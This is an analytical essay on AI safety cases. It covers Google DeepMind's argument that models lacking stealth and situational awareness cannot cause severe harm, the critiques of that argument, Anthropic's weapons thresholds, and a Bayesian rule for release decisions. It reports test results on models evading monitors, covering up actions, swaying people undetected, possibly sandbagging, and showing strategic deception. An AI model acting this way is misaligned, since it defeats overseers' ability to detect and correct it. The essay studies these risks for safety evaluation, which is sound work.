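The case for top human-level stealth rests on the claim that people under ordinary oversight "cannot cause severe harm". The reviewers looked for cases in which such people had caused severe harm. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers estimated the losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more, although the title of the article they cite gives £2.3 billion as the maximum. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent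 more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

The CrowdStrike incident contradicts the claim as the company worded it, but Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so it isn't a counterexample, at least by their own definition.

Both were accidents, whereas the company's argument is about deliberate, covert harm. They still show that a single approved change can do enormous damage and that ordinary checks can miss it. If a harmful change can get through by mistake, a deliberate one might not require the stealth of the most skilled humans. But engineers make vast numbers of changes, and the public hears mainly about the bad ones that got through. A saboteur may have only a few chances before someone notices. The accidents are therefore a good reason to doubt that the bar should be as high as "top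 human-level", but not to conclude that a saboteur needs no stealth.

The reviewers mention a closer example only in passing. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost nearly €5 billion on unauthorised trades that one of its traders had deliberately concealed. The loss was far above the reviewers' threshold, though the trader presumably wanted to make a profit, not to damage the bank. The reviewers don't count his behaviour as top human-level stealth. A defender of the argument could reply that anyone who hides trades on that scale is among the most skilled, and nobody can settle this until the company defines the term.

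### What the cited sources support

Google DeepMind gave "expert consensus" as its evidence that severe harm requires basic situational awareness, and cited two works. One, by Ajeya Cotra, describes a model that acquires misaligned goals in training and deceives its overseers by reasoning about its own situation. The reviewers accept that this supports the view that deliberate scheming takes some situational awareness, but it doesn't establish how much. The other, by Richard Ngo and colleagues, treats situational awareness as an important part of deception, but also discusses failures that don't involve situational awareness, such as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training scores it.

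The company cited three more papers on the level of situational awareness required. Two mainly measure the skill, and in both it appears to increase with model size. The third connects a model's knowledge of itself to its actions, which is closer to the company's concern. None establishes the level at which a model becomes dangerous. The reviewers conclude that the sources support, at most, the view that situational awareness comes in degrees and is relevant to safety.

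The missing threshold weakens the argument only if severe harm requires less than "basic" awareness. If it requires more, a model without even the basic level still lacks what it needs. The reviewers suspect that less than the basic level might be enough when other parts of the system supply the information.

The reviewers found less evidence for the stealth requirement. The diagram refers to "threat modelling and examples", but they found only a short paragraph comparing AI agents with employees, and no worked examples or case studies. The comparison assumes that ordinary oversight has prevented severe harm by insiders, that the company will watch AI agents at least as closely as people, and that agents and people are similar enough to compare. The company's own caveats cast doubt on the last two assumptions. AI agents can work faster than people, they may produce more code than anyone can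 review properly, and commercial pressure may lead a company to check them less.

### What the failed tests showed

The reviewers count the eleven awareness tests as about three distinct tests. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it couldn't complete its task without changing a configuration file. The other two each tested something different. If each independent failure halved the odds that a model has the skill, eleven such failures would divide the odds by about 2,000, while three would divide them by 8.

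The tests also measured awareness together with other abilities. A model might understand its situation and still fail because it gives up early, handles tools badly, or chooses not to act. Most of the tests ran in a single session, so they would miss awareness that a model builds up over weeks of work by storing information. The reviewers therefore regard failure as only weak evidence that a model lacks the awareness that matters in practice.

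This criticism applies to the step from failing the test to lacking the skill. It matters less when judging whether the model could cause harm. A model that gives up easily and can't use its tools would probably be bad at sabotage, however well it understands its situation. But better software could correct those weaknesses, and the old test results would then be much less reassuring.

The reviewers thought only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported the company's conclusion. One tested whether a model could cover up an action, and the other whether it could get past an automated monitor. A third, on breaking rules over a long task, depended heavily on planning ability. They considered the other two weak as tests of stealth, and in one place described them as weak evidence against the company's claim. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions between 35 and 56 per cent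 of the time without detection. That result is not reassuring, though it may reflect persuasiveness more than stealth.

For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They sorted the answers into five categories, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro or the tests | Reviewers' judgement |
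|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth that real scheming takes | Moderate confirmation |
| The model does worse than people on the stealth tests | Moderate confirmation |
| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak confirmation |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | Weak confirmation |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate confirmation |
| The model lacks sufficient awareness | Weak confirmation |

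The reviewers rated claims about performance on the tests higher than claims about what the model could do in use. They assessed only whether the model lacks each skill and did not assess how often a model can cause severe harm without it.

The reviewers' question expresses a likelihood ratio in words, but they did not publish numbers because they considered the probabilities too subjective and the tests too interdependent. The two reviewers who did this part of the work found that it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but they did not find the results directly useful.

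Without numbers, a reader can't tell how weak "weak" is. Suppose there is an even chance that a model has the relevant awareness. If models without it are 1.2 times as likely to produce these test results as models with it, the chance falls to 45 per cent. If they are three times as likely, it falls to 25 per cent. The reviewers describe the awareness failures as "only slightly more expected" if the model lacks the skill, which suggests a ratio closer to 1.2.

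Google DeepMind also had evidence that did not depend on these sixteen tests. Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how an external group gave a preview version of the model goals it could achieve only through deception, scheming or sabotage. The group found the model's scheming ability similar to that of other models, and judged it not capable enough to cause catastrophic harm in the runs where it did scheme. This is more direct evidence about harm, but it comes from a limited set of artificial situations. The report describes the company's own tests as evidence that the risk of severe harm is "low", which is a weaker and more defensible claim than "could not".

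### Doubts the developer had already listed

The reviewers' main list contains 20 defeaters, and they mark ten as doubts that Google DeepMind had already raised. The company had noted that its tests might be too hard or too specific, that the model might have underperformed on purpose, and that its comparisons with people were few and noisy.

The company had itself acknowledged that a model with superhuman ability in coding or cybersecurity might cause harm without triggering oversight, even if it was not very stealthy. Such a model would be an exception to the claim that severe harm requires top human-level stealth, yet the company still wrote "could not" in its diagram. It replied that the argument would nevertheless hold in the near future, but it did not estimate how likely the exceptions were or explain why the remaining risk was acceptable.

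Even if the argument holds now, it may not hold for long. The company limited it to immediate successors of the tested model within four months. The reviewers point out that situational awareness makes a model more useful, and that stealth draws on planning and creativity, which customers also want. Developers are therefore working to give their models the skills that the argument relies on them lacking.

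Some of the reviewers' demands would be hard for any AI developer to meet. They observe that systems capable of severe harm must typically be shown to have a probability of failure of around one in a billion, and that no known method can show this by testing behaviour alone. By the rule of three, such a test would need about three billion independent trials without a failure. The reviewers acknowledge that the gaps they found reflect the state of the whole field and not just one company. They also praise Google DeepMind for designing thoughtful tests, publishing them and setting out its argument more explicitly than most developers do. If the company had only stated that the risk was low, the reviewers would have had much less to criticise.

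### Later versions of the argument

In September 2025 Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which governs its tests for severe risks, still described its capability levels for misalignment as exploratory and "intended for illustration only". Two months later the company used the two-skill argument again for a new model. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists 3 of 11 awareness tests and 1 of 4 stealth tests as solved. Nine of the awareness tests are so similar that it matters which three the model solved, and the total doesn't show that.

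The argument had also become more important. Outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro had a "substantial propensity" for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. The company still concluded that severe harm was "very unlikely", because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. The original argument was about a hypothetical misaligned model, whereas the company was now using this one to explain why deception that testers had seen was not a greater concern. The wording had improved, because it cited shortcomings in both skills, as the reviewers would later recommend, and called severe harm very unlikely rather than impossible.

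Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that the company reported the next model did better than Gemini 3 Pro on the misalignment tests, but judged it too inconsistent to reach the level of concern. This is less reassuring than finding that the model can't do the tasks at all, because an inconsistent model can still succeed through repeated attempts.

Google DeepMind revised its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review. The framework now has a formal "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness. It defines stealth as the ability to get around "basic oversight mechanisms", a lower bar than matching the most skilled humans. Once a model reaches this level, the company will periodically assess the remaining risk, including the risk from using the model internally, and add safeguards if that risk is unacceptable.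 The framework requires a full safety case only at higher levels.

The revision keeps the inability argument for models that reach none of the levels. Google DeepMind will treat the risk from such a model as acceptable because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" to contribute substantially to serious harm. The company does not appear to have published a reply to the review.

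## When is a failed precursor test enough to support a deployment decision?

Whether a failed precursor test justifies releasing a model depends on how much worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to hold back a harmless one. The worse a dangerous release would be by comparison, the lower the chance that the model is dangerous must be before release makes sense.

### Weighing a dangerous release against a needless delay

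Let L be the harm from releasing a dangerous model divided by the harm from needlessly delaying a harmless one, and suppose that L is 100. In the 100-model example, 65 models can't find flaws, but one of them can break into the power company anyway. Releasing all 65 would do as much harm as 100 needless delays, because one is dangerous. Holding back all 65 would needlessly delay 64 harmless models. Holding them back does less harm, so the missing skill doesn't justify release, even though it lowers the chance that a model is dangerous to 1.5 per cent.

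In general, release is the better choice if the probability of T multiplied by L is no greater than the probability of not T. Dividing one probability by the other turns this into a rule about odds:

**release if the posterior odds are at most 1/L**

Since the posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, the test result has to meet this condition:

**likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × prior odds)**

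Kaur derives the same threshold for red-team tests. In the power company example, the prior is 20 per cent, or odds of 0.25, so the ratio must be no higher than 1/(100 × 0.25), or 0.04. With ε at 5 per cent and b at 80 per cent, the ratio can't fall below 0.0625, so the test can't justify release by itself. It could only do so if ε were 3.2 per cent or less.

The rule compares average costs, so it uses the average estimate of ε. If an evaluator starts from a uniform prior, finding the skill in all of 30 independent capable models lowers that average to 3.1 per cent, which is just enough. An evaluator who wants 95 per cent confidence that ε is below 3.2 per cent needs 93 such models. The model being tested must also fail enough runs to rule out bad luck. If ε is 3 per cent and the test misses the skill in 30 per cent of runs on models that have it, five failures leave the ratio slightly above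 0.04, and a sixth brings it below that.

Kaur applies the rule to a regulator who starts from even odds and also sets L at 100, which makes the required ratio 0.01. To distinguish a harm rate of 1 in 100 from a rate half as high, the regulator would need to see no harmful answers to 915 prompts. The number rises to 9,204 prompts for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 for a rate of 1 in 10,000. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviews has 2,100 prompts, which is enough only for the rate of 1 in 100.

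An L of 100 is only an illustration. Suppose a successful attack would cost $10 billion, there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody would use a capable model to carry one out, and a delay costs $10 million. The expected cost of a dangerous release is then $1 billion, which is 100 times the cost of a delay, so L is 100. If the attack would cost $1 trillion, L is 10,000 and ε has to be about 0.03 per cent or less. It would be hard to support such a low figure by counting exceptions, since even the average estimate would require more than 3,000 capable models without an exception.

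Developers also have a reason to choose a low L. They pay for a delay themselves, while other people would suffer most of the damage from an attack. An L that counts only the developer's own losses will therefore be lower than one that counts everyone's.

### More capable models need stronger evidence

As models improve, the prior probability that a new one can do the threat task rises, so the same failed test may no longer be enough. In the next table, L is still 100 and b is still 80 per cent.

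| Prior | Required ratio | Highest acceptable ε | Estimate if ε is 5% | Enough for release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.19 | 15% | 0.3% | Yes |
| 10% | 0.09 | 7.2% | 0.7% | Yes |
| 20% | 0.04 | 3.2% | 1.5% | No |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.8% | 5.9% | No |
| 80% | 0.0025 | 0.2% | 20% | No |

The same failed test could have justified releasing last year's model, at a prior of 10 per cent, but not this year's if its prior is above about 14 per cent.

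The table understates the problem because it holds b fixed. As harmless models improve, fewer of them lack the skill, so b falls. Among the 40 recent models in the earlier example, the prior was 50 per cent and b was only 20 per cent. The highest acceptable ε is then 0.2 per cent. An evaluator starting from a uniform prior on ε would need to observe about 500 capable models without an exception to get an estimate that low.

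A developer whose evidence falls short can test a second skill. In the toolkit example, where the toolkit caused half of each skill's exceptions, a model that lacked both flaw-finding and exploit-writing had a 0.85 per cent chance of being able to break in. That is just low enough to support deployment when L is 100. If the toolkit caused all the exceptions, the chance would be 1.6 per cent, which is too high.

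Safeguards can also make up the shortfall by reducing the harm a dangerous model would do. If they halve the expected damage, L falls from 100 to 50 and the required ratio rises from 0.04 to 0.08, so the single failed test is enough. If they prevent 90 per cent of the damage, an ε of up to 32 per cent is acceptable at a prior of 20 per cent. The developer then needs evidence that the safeguards work against a determined attacker, but the precursor skill no longer has to be almost indispensable.

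### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Anthropic's recent decisions about chemical and biological weapons combine safeguards with claims that its models lack certain abilities. Its "CB-2" threshold concerns novel weapons. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, concludes that the model falls short of this threshold because weak novel ideas, poor strategic judgement, poor technical calibration and mistakes that take expertise to catch "prevent" it from replacing scarce talent. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the newer model did not improve on several weaknesses the company had considered "disqualifying", but concludes that they "limit" its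 ability to replace scarce expertise. "Prevent" and "disqualifying" imply that no model with these weaknesses could do the job, whereas "limit" leaves room for exceptions.

The argument depends on two necessity claims. One is that a team can't develop a novel weapon without rare expertise. Anthropic builds this into the threshold by calling such expertise the "primary barrier", which is a weaker claim than saying nobody can get around it. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the company previously asked whether a model would significantly help threat actors in general. He objects that the new wording presumes that scarce expertise is the only bottleneck that matters and that a novel pathogen requires it. If he is right, a model could greatly help a weapons team and still fall below the threshold.

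The other claim is that a model with these weaknesses can't replace the expert. That is plausible for a model working alone, since a specialist with poor judgement and no new ideas would not be world-leading. But the threshold is about a team that uses the model, and its members may have the judgement the model lacks.

In one of Anthropic's tests, five teams, each with a PhD-level biologist and someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders couldn't reliably tell their submissions from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and the firm that helped run the exercise both concluded that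 the generalists had largely overcome the expertise gap in this scenario. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

The exercise is evidence that people can compensate for some of the model's weaknesses, and it came from the same round of testing that led the company to call those weaknesses preventive. It doesn't refute the company's conclusion, because the teams wrote plans but didn't have to carry them out, there were only five teams, and a specialist in plant disease isn't necessarily one of the best in the world.

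Other results support Anthropic's position. When it asked its own science fellows to attempt a harmful design with the model's help, experts judged the plans only marginally feasible, and the fellows had to draw on their own expertise to get useful answers. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. In the expert red-teaming, no specialist rated a model's help at 4 out of 4, the level of a world-leading expert. But of the three chemistry experts, two rated the model's help at the level of a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero. With such a small panel, the lack of a top score is weak evidence about what a better user could get from the model.

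Anthropic is probably right about the threshold, but it mostly assumes that the weaknesses are disqualifying instead of showing how often a team could work around them. The company says it holds its judgement of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". It also released the general-access version, Claude Fable 5.1, with extra biological safeguards, and used the same expanded safeguards for Opus 5.5. These safeguards are a reasonable response to a necessity claim that may be false, because they lower L in the cases where the claim is false.

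In 2025, Anthropic took a more cautious position on a lower threshold. According to a summary of its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the company could not rule out that Opus 4 would give people significant help with biological weapons, so it released the model under the stricter safeguards called ASL-3. It applied them without proof that the model was dangerous, because it lacked adequate evidence that the model was harmless.

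Anthropic also treats inability as one claim among several when it considers misaligned models. The argument in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has eight main claims. The first is that the company's models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities, though the report lists stronger covert capabilities than expected as a limitation. A later claim is that the company's list of threats is adequate, and others concern how likely misalignment is and whether the company would contain the resulting harm. An exception to one claim need not defeat the whole argument, provided that the same cause doesn't defeat several claims at once. Google DeepMind relies more heavily on inability, because it takes a score below an alert threshold as grounds to assume that a model has not reached the critical level.

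### Comparing a new model with an older one

A developer can also argue that a new model is no more capable than one it has already judged acceptable. In June, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Sonnet 5 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research because it scored below Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. Anthropic also described Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 in AI research ability, and said Opus 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers.

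This argument can hold even if no single skill is necessary, but it requires the tests to cover everything that matters, so that a model with lower scores can't have a dangerous strength that nobody measured. A developer might know this from experience if skills have always improved together across models in the same family, but can't assume it for a model trained in a new way.

Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, accepts the comparison between Opus 5 and Mythos, provided somebody has confirmed that a faster model at half the price doesn't change the answer. Two models with the same scores can pose different risks if one is cheaper, because an attacker gets more attempts for the same money. If each independent attempt succeeds 1 per cent of the time, doubling the number of attempts from 100 to 200 raises the chance of at least one success from 63 to 87 per cent.

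Small changes can also add up unnoticed when a developer compares each model only with the last. Suppose the first model had a 0.5 per cent chance of being able to do the threat task, and each successor raises the odds by 20 per cent. The fourth successor would exceed the limit for an L of 100. A developer can catch this by returning to the original estimate each time and counting all the changes since.

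For AI research, Anthropic also uses measures closer to the outcome it worries about. It reports that Opus 5.5 remains far from substituting for its scientists and engineers, and that internal measures don't show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. If the pace hasn't doubled, it doesn't matter which skills a doubling would require. But these measures cover models the company has already been using, and may be weak evidence of what a newly finished model will do after months of use.

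Anthropic adds that external tests were consistent with its conclusion. METR (2026) had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks, including a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. It called the evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. The evaluation is useful independent evidence about the model's abilities, but it is not an outside ruling that the model is below the threshold.

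### Why a pass settles little

Critics can find a reason to doubt almost any passed test. A model that answers hard virology questions may be unable to work out why an experiment failed. If it can do that for a specialist, it may still be useless to a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. If it helps beginners with separate laboratory tasks, they may still be unable to complete a whole project. People tend to be reassured when a model fails any of these tests, but ask for a harder one when it passes. A model could then become dangerous before any result looked strong enough to justify an expensive delay.

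Claude Mythos 5.1 passed several such tests. It scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable, and 0.58 on a set of virology questions for which experts averaged 0.221. Anthropic concluded only that the model "may" cross its CB-1 threshold, which covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons. It applied the safeguards for models that cross the threshold without waiting for a conclusive test.

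The decision rule supports delaying release after a pass. In the 100-model example, 19 of the 35 models with the flaw-finding skill can break in, so a pass raises the estimate from 20 to 54 per cent. This is far from proof, but a delay doesn't require proof. Releasing the model without safeguards would be right only if L were below 16/19, or about 0.84, which means that a dangerous release would have to do less harm than a needless delay. At an L of 100, the chance of danger would have to be below 1 per cent to justify releasing the model without safeguards.

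A failure also becomes less reassuring as developers move to harder tests. In an earlier table, 40 per cent of capable models and 98 per cent of incapable ones lacked a harder skill, finding a subtle flaw in a large program. Suppose every model with this skill can also find the planted flaw in one file. The 100 models then divide as follows, with fractions because the figures are averages.

| Result | Can break in | Can't break in | Chance of being able to break in |
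|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the easier test | 1 | 64 | 1.5% |
| Passes the easier test, fails the harder one | 7 | 14.4 | 33% |
| Passes both tests | 12 | 1.6 | 88% |

A failure on the easier test is strongly reassuring. A model that passes it and then fails the harder one has a 33 per cent chance of being able to break in, which is higher than the 20 per cent before any testing. If the developer reported only the latest failure, a reader would estimate the chance at 9.3 per cent. A failure is therefore reassuring on an easy test that few capable models fail and many harmless models fail, but much less so on the last of several tests, each introduced because models had passed the one before.

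Mowshowitz argues in *Claude Opus 4.6* that if a model aces every test for a property, the developer should either presume that the model has the property or admit that the tests were inadequate. Developers could settle this before testing by agreeing on a result that would justify a burdensome response. For biological weapons, the best candidate for such a test is a trial in which beginners try to complete a whole project with harmless materials, some with the model and some without. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was a step toward this. If both groups did well, the result would be alarming, but restricting the model would do little to reduce the danger.

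### What a report should state

A reader can't apply the decision rule knowing only that a model failed a test. Kaur proposes a template of 22 entries that a laboratory should publish with any red-team test that found no harm. The entries include the number of independent trials, the threshold for acting, and the rate at which the same procedure brings out the harm in a reference model known to be capable of it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report this rate.

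A shorter list is enough for a failed precursor test. The entries below are invented and use the power company example.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The threat task and its user | A criminal with no inside knowledge breaks into the company's network with the model's help |
| The grounds for necessity | The attacker needs a flaw to exploit. Known exceptions are published flaws, comparing security updates and stolen passwords |
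| A bound on ε | None of 20 independent capable models lacked the skill, so the average estimate is 4.5% and the upper bound is 13.9% |
| An estimate of b | 80% of comparable models that can't break in lack the skill |
| The miss rate on a reference model | A model that can break into a replica of the network, and has found planted flaws before, failed 30% of runs |
| The prior | 20%, based on how many comparable models can break into the replica |
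| The result | The new model failed all ten independent runs |

With these entries, the average estimate of ε gives the model a 1.4 per cent chance of being able to break in, and the upper bound gives 4.2 per cent. Neither is low enough when L is 100. Using the average estimate, the failed test would be enough for a reader who thinks a dangerous release would be only 50 times as bad as a delay, or for one who keeps L at 100 but has good reason to put the prior at 10 per cent.

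The developer should base the prior on evidence other than the failed test. If it chooses a low prior because the model did badly at finding flaws, and then lowers the estimate again for the same failures, it counts those failures twice. It should also set L before it sees the result. Kaur recommends registering the decision criteria in advance because a company with a finished model has an obvious motive to conclude that its evidence is sufficient.

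The estimate of b may be the hardest to obtain, because it requires models that the evaluator knows cannot do the threat task. Kaur describes a similar difficulty with red-team tests, which require knowing how often a procedure would succeed against an acceptable model. The cautious solution for a precursor test is to use the lowest plausible value of b. If b could be between 40 and 80 per cent, using 40 instead of 80 doubles the ratio and raises the average estimate in the example from 1.4 to 2.8 per cent.

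The report also has to state what the testers counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts led to a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The testers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that would lead to a harmful response, but not how often a user would receive one. Similarly, "failed ten runs" could mean ten attempts at one planted flaw or one attempt at each of ten flaws, and the evidence would differ.

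Few published documents contain this much detail. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outcomes and an exact number of trials, and none that said how closely the trials were related. Kaur thinks developers could fill in most of the template from data they already hold. Those data can supply the counts and the miss rate, but estimating ε requires data on models that can do the threat task, which may belong to other companies. A developer without access to such models can still publish the exceptions it knows of and the range of ε it assumed.
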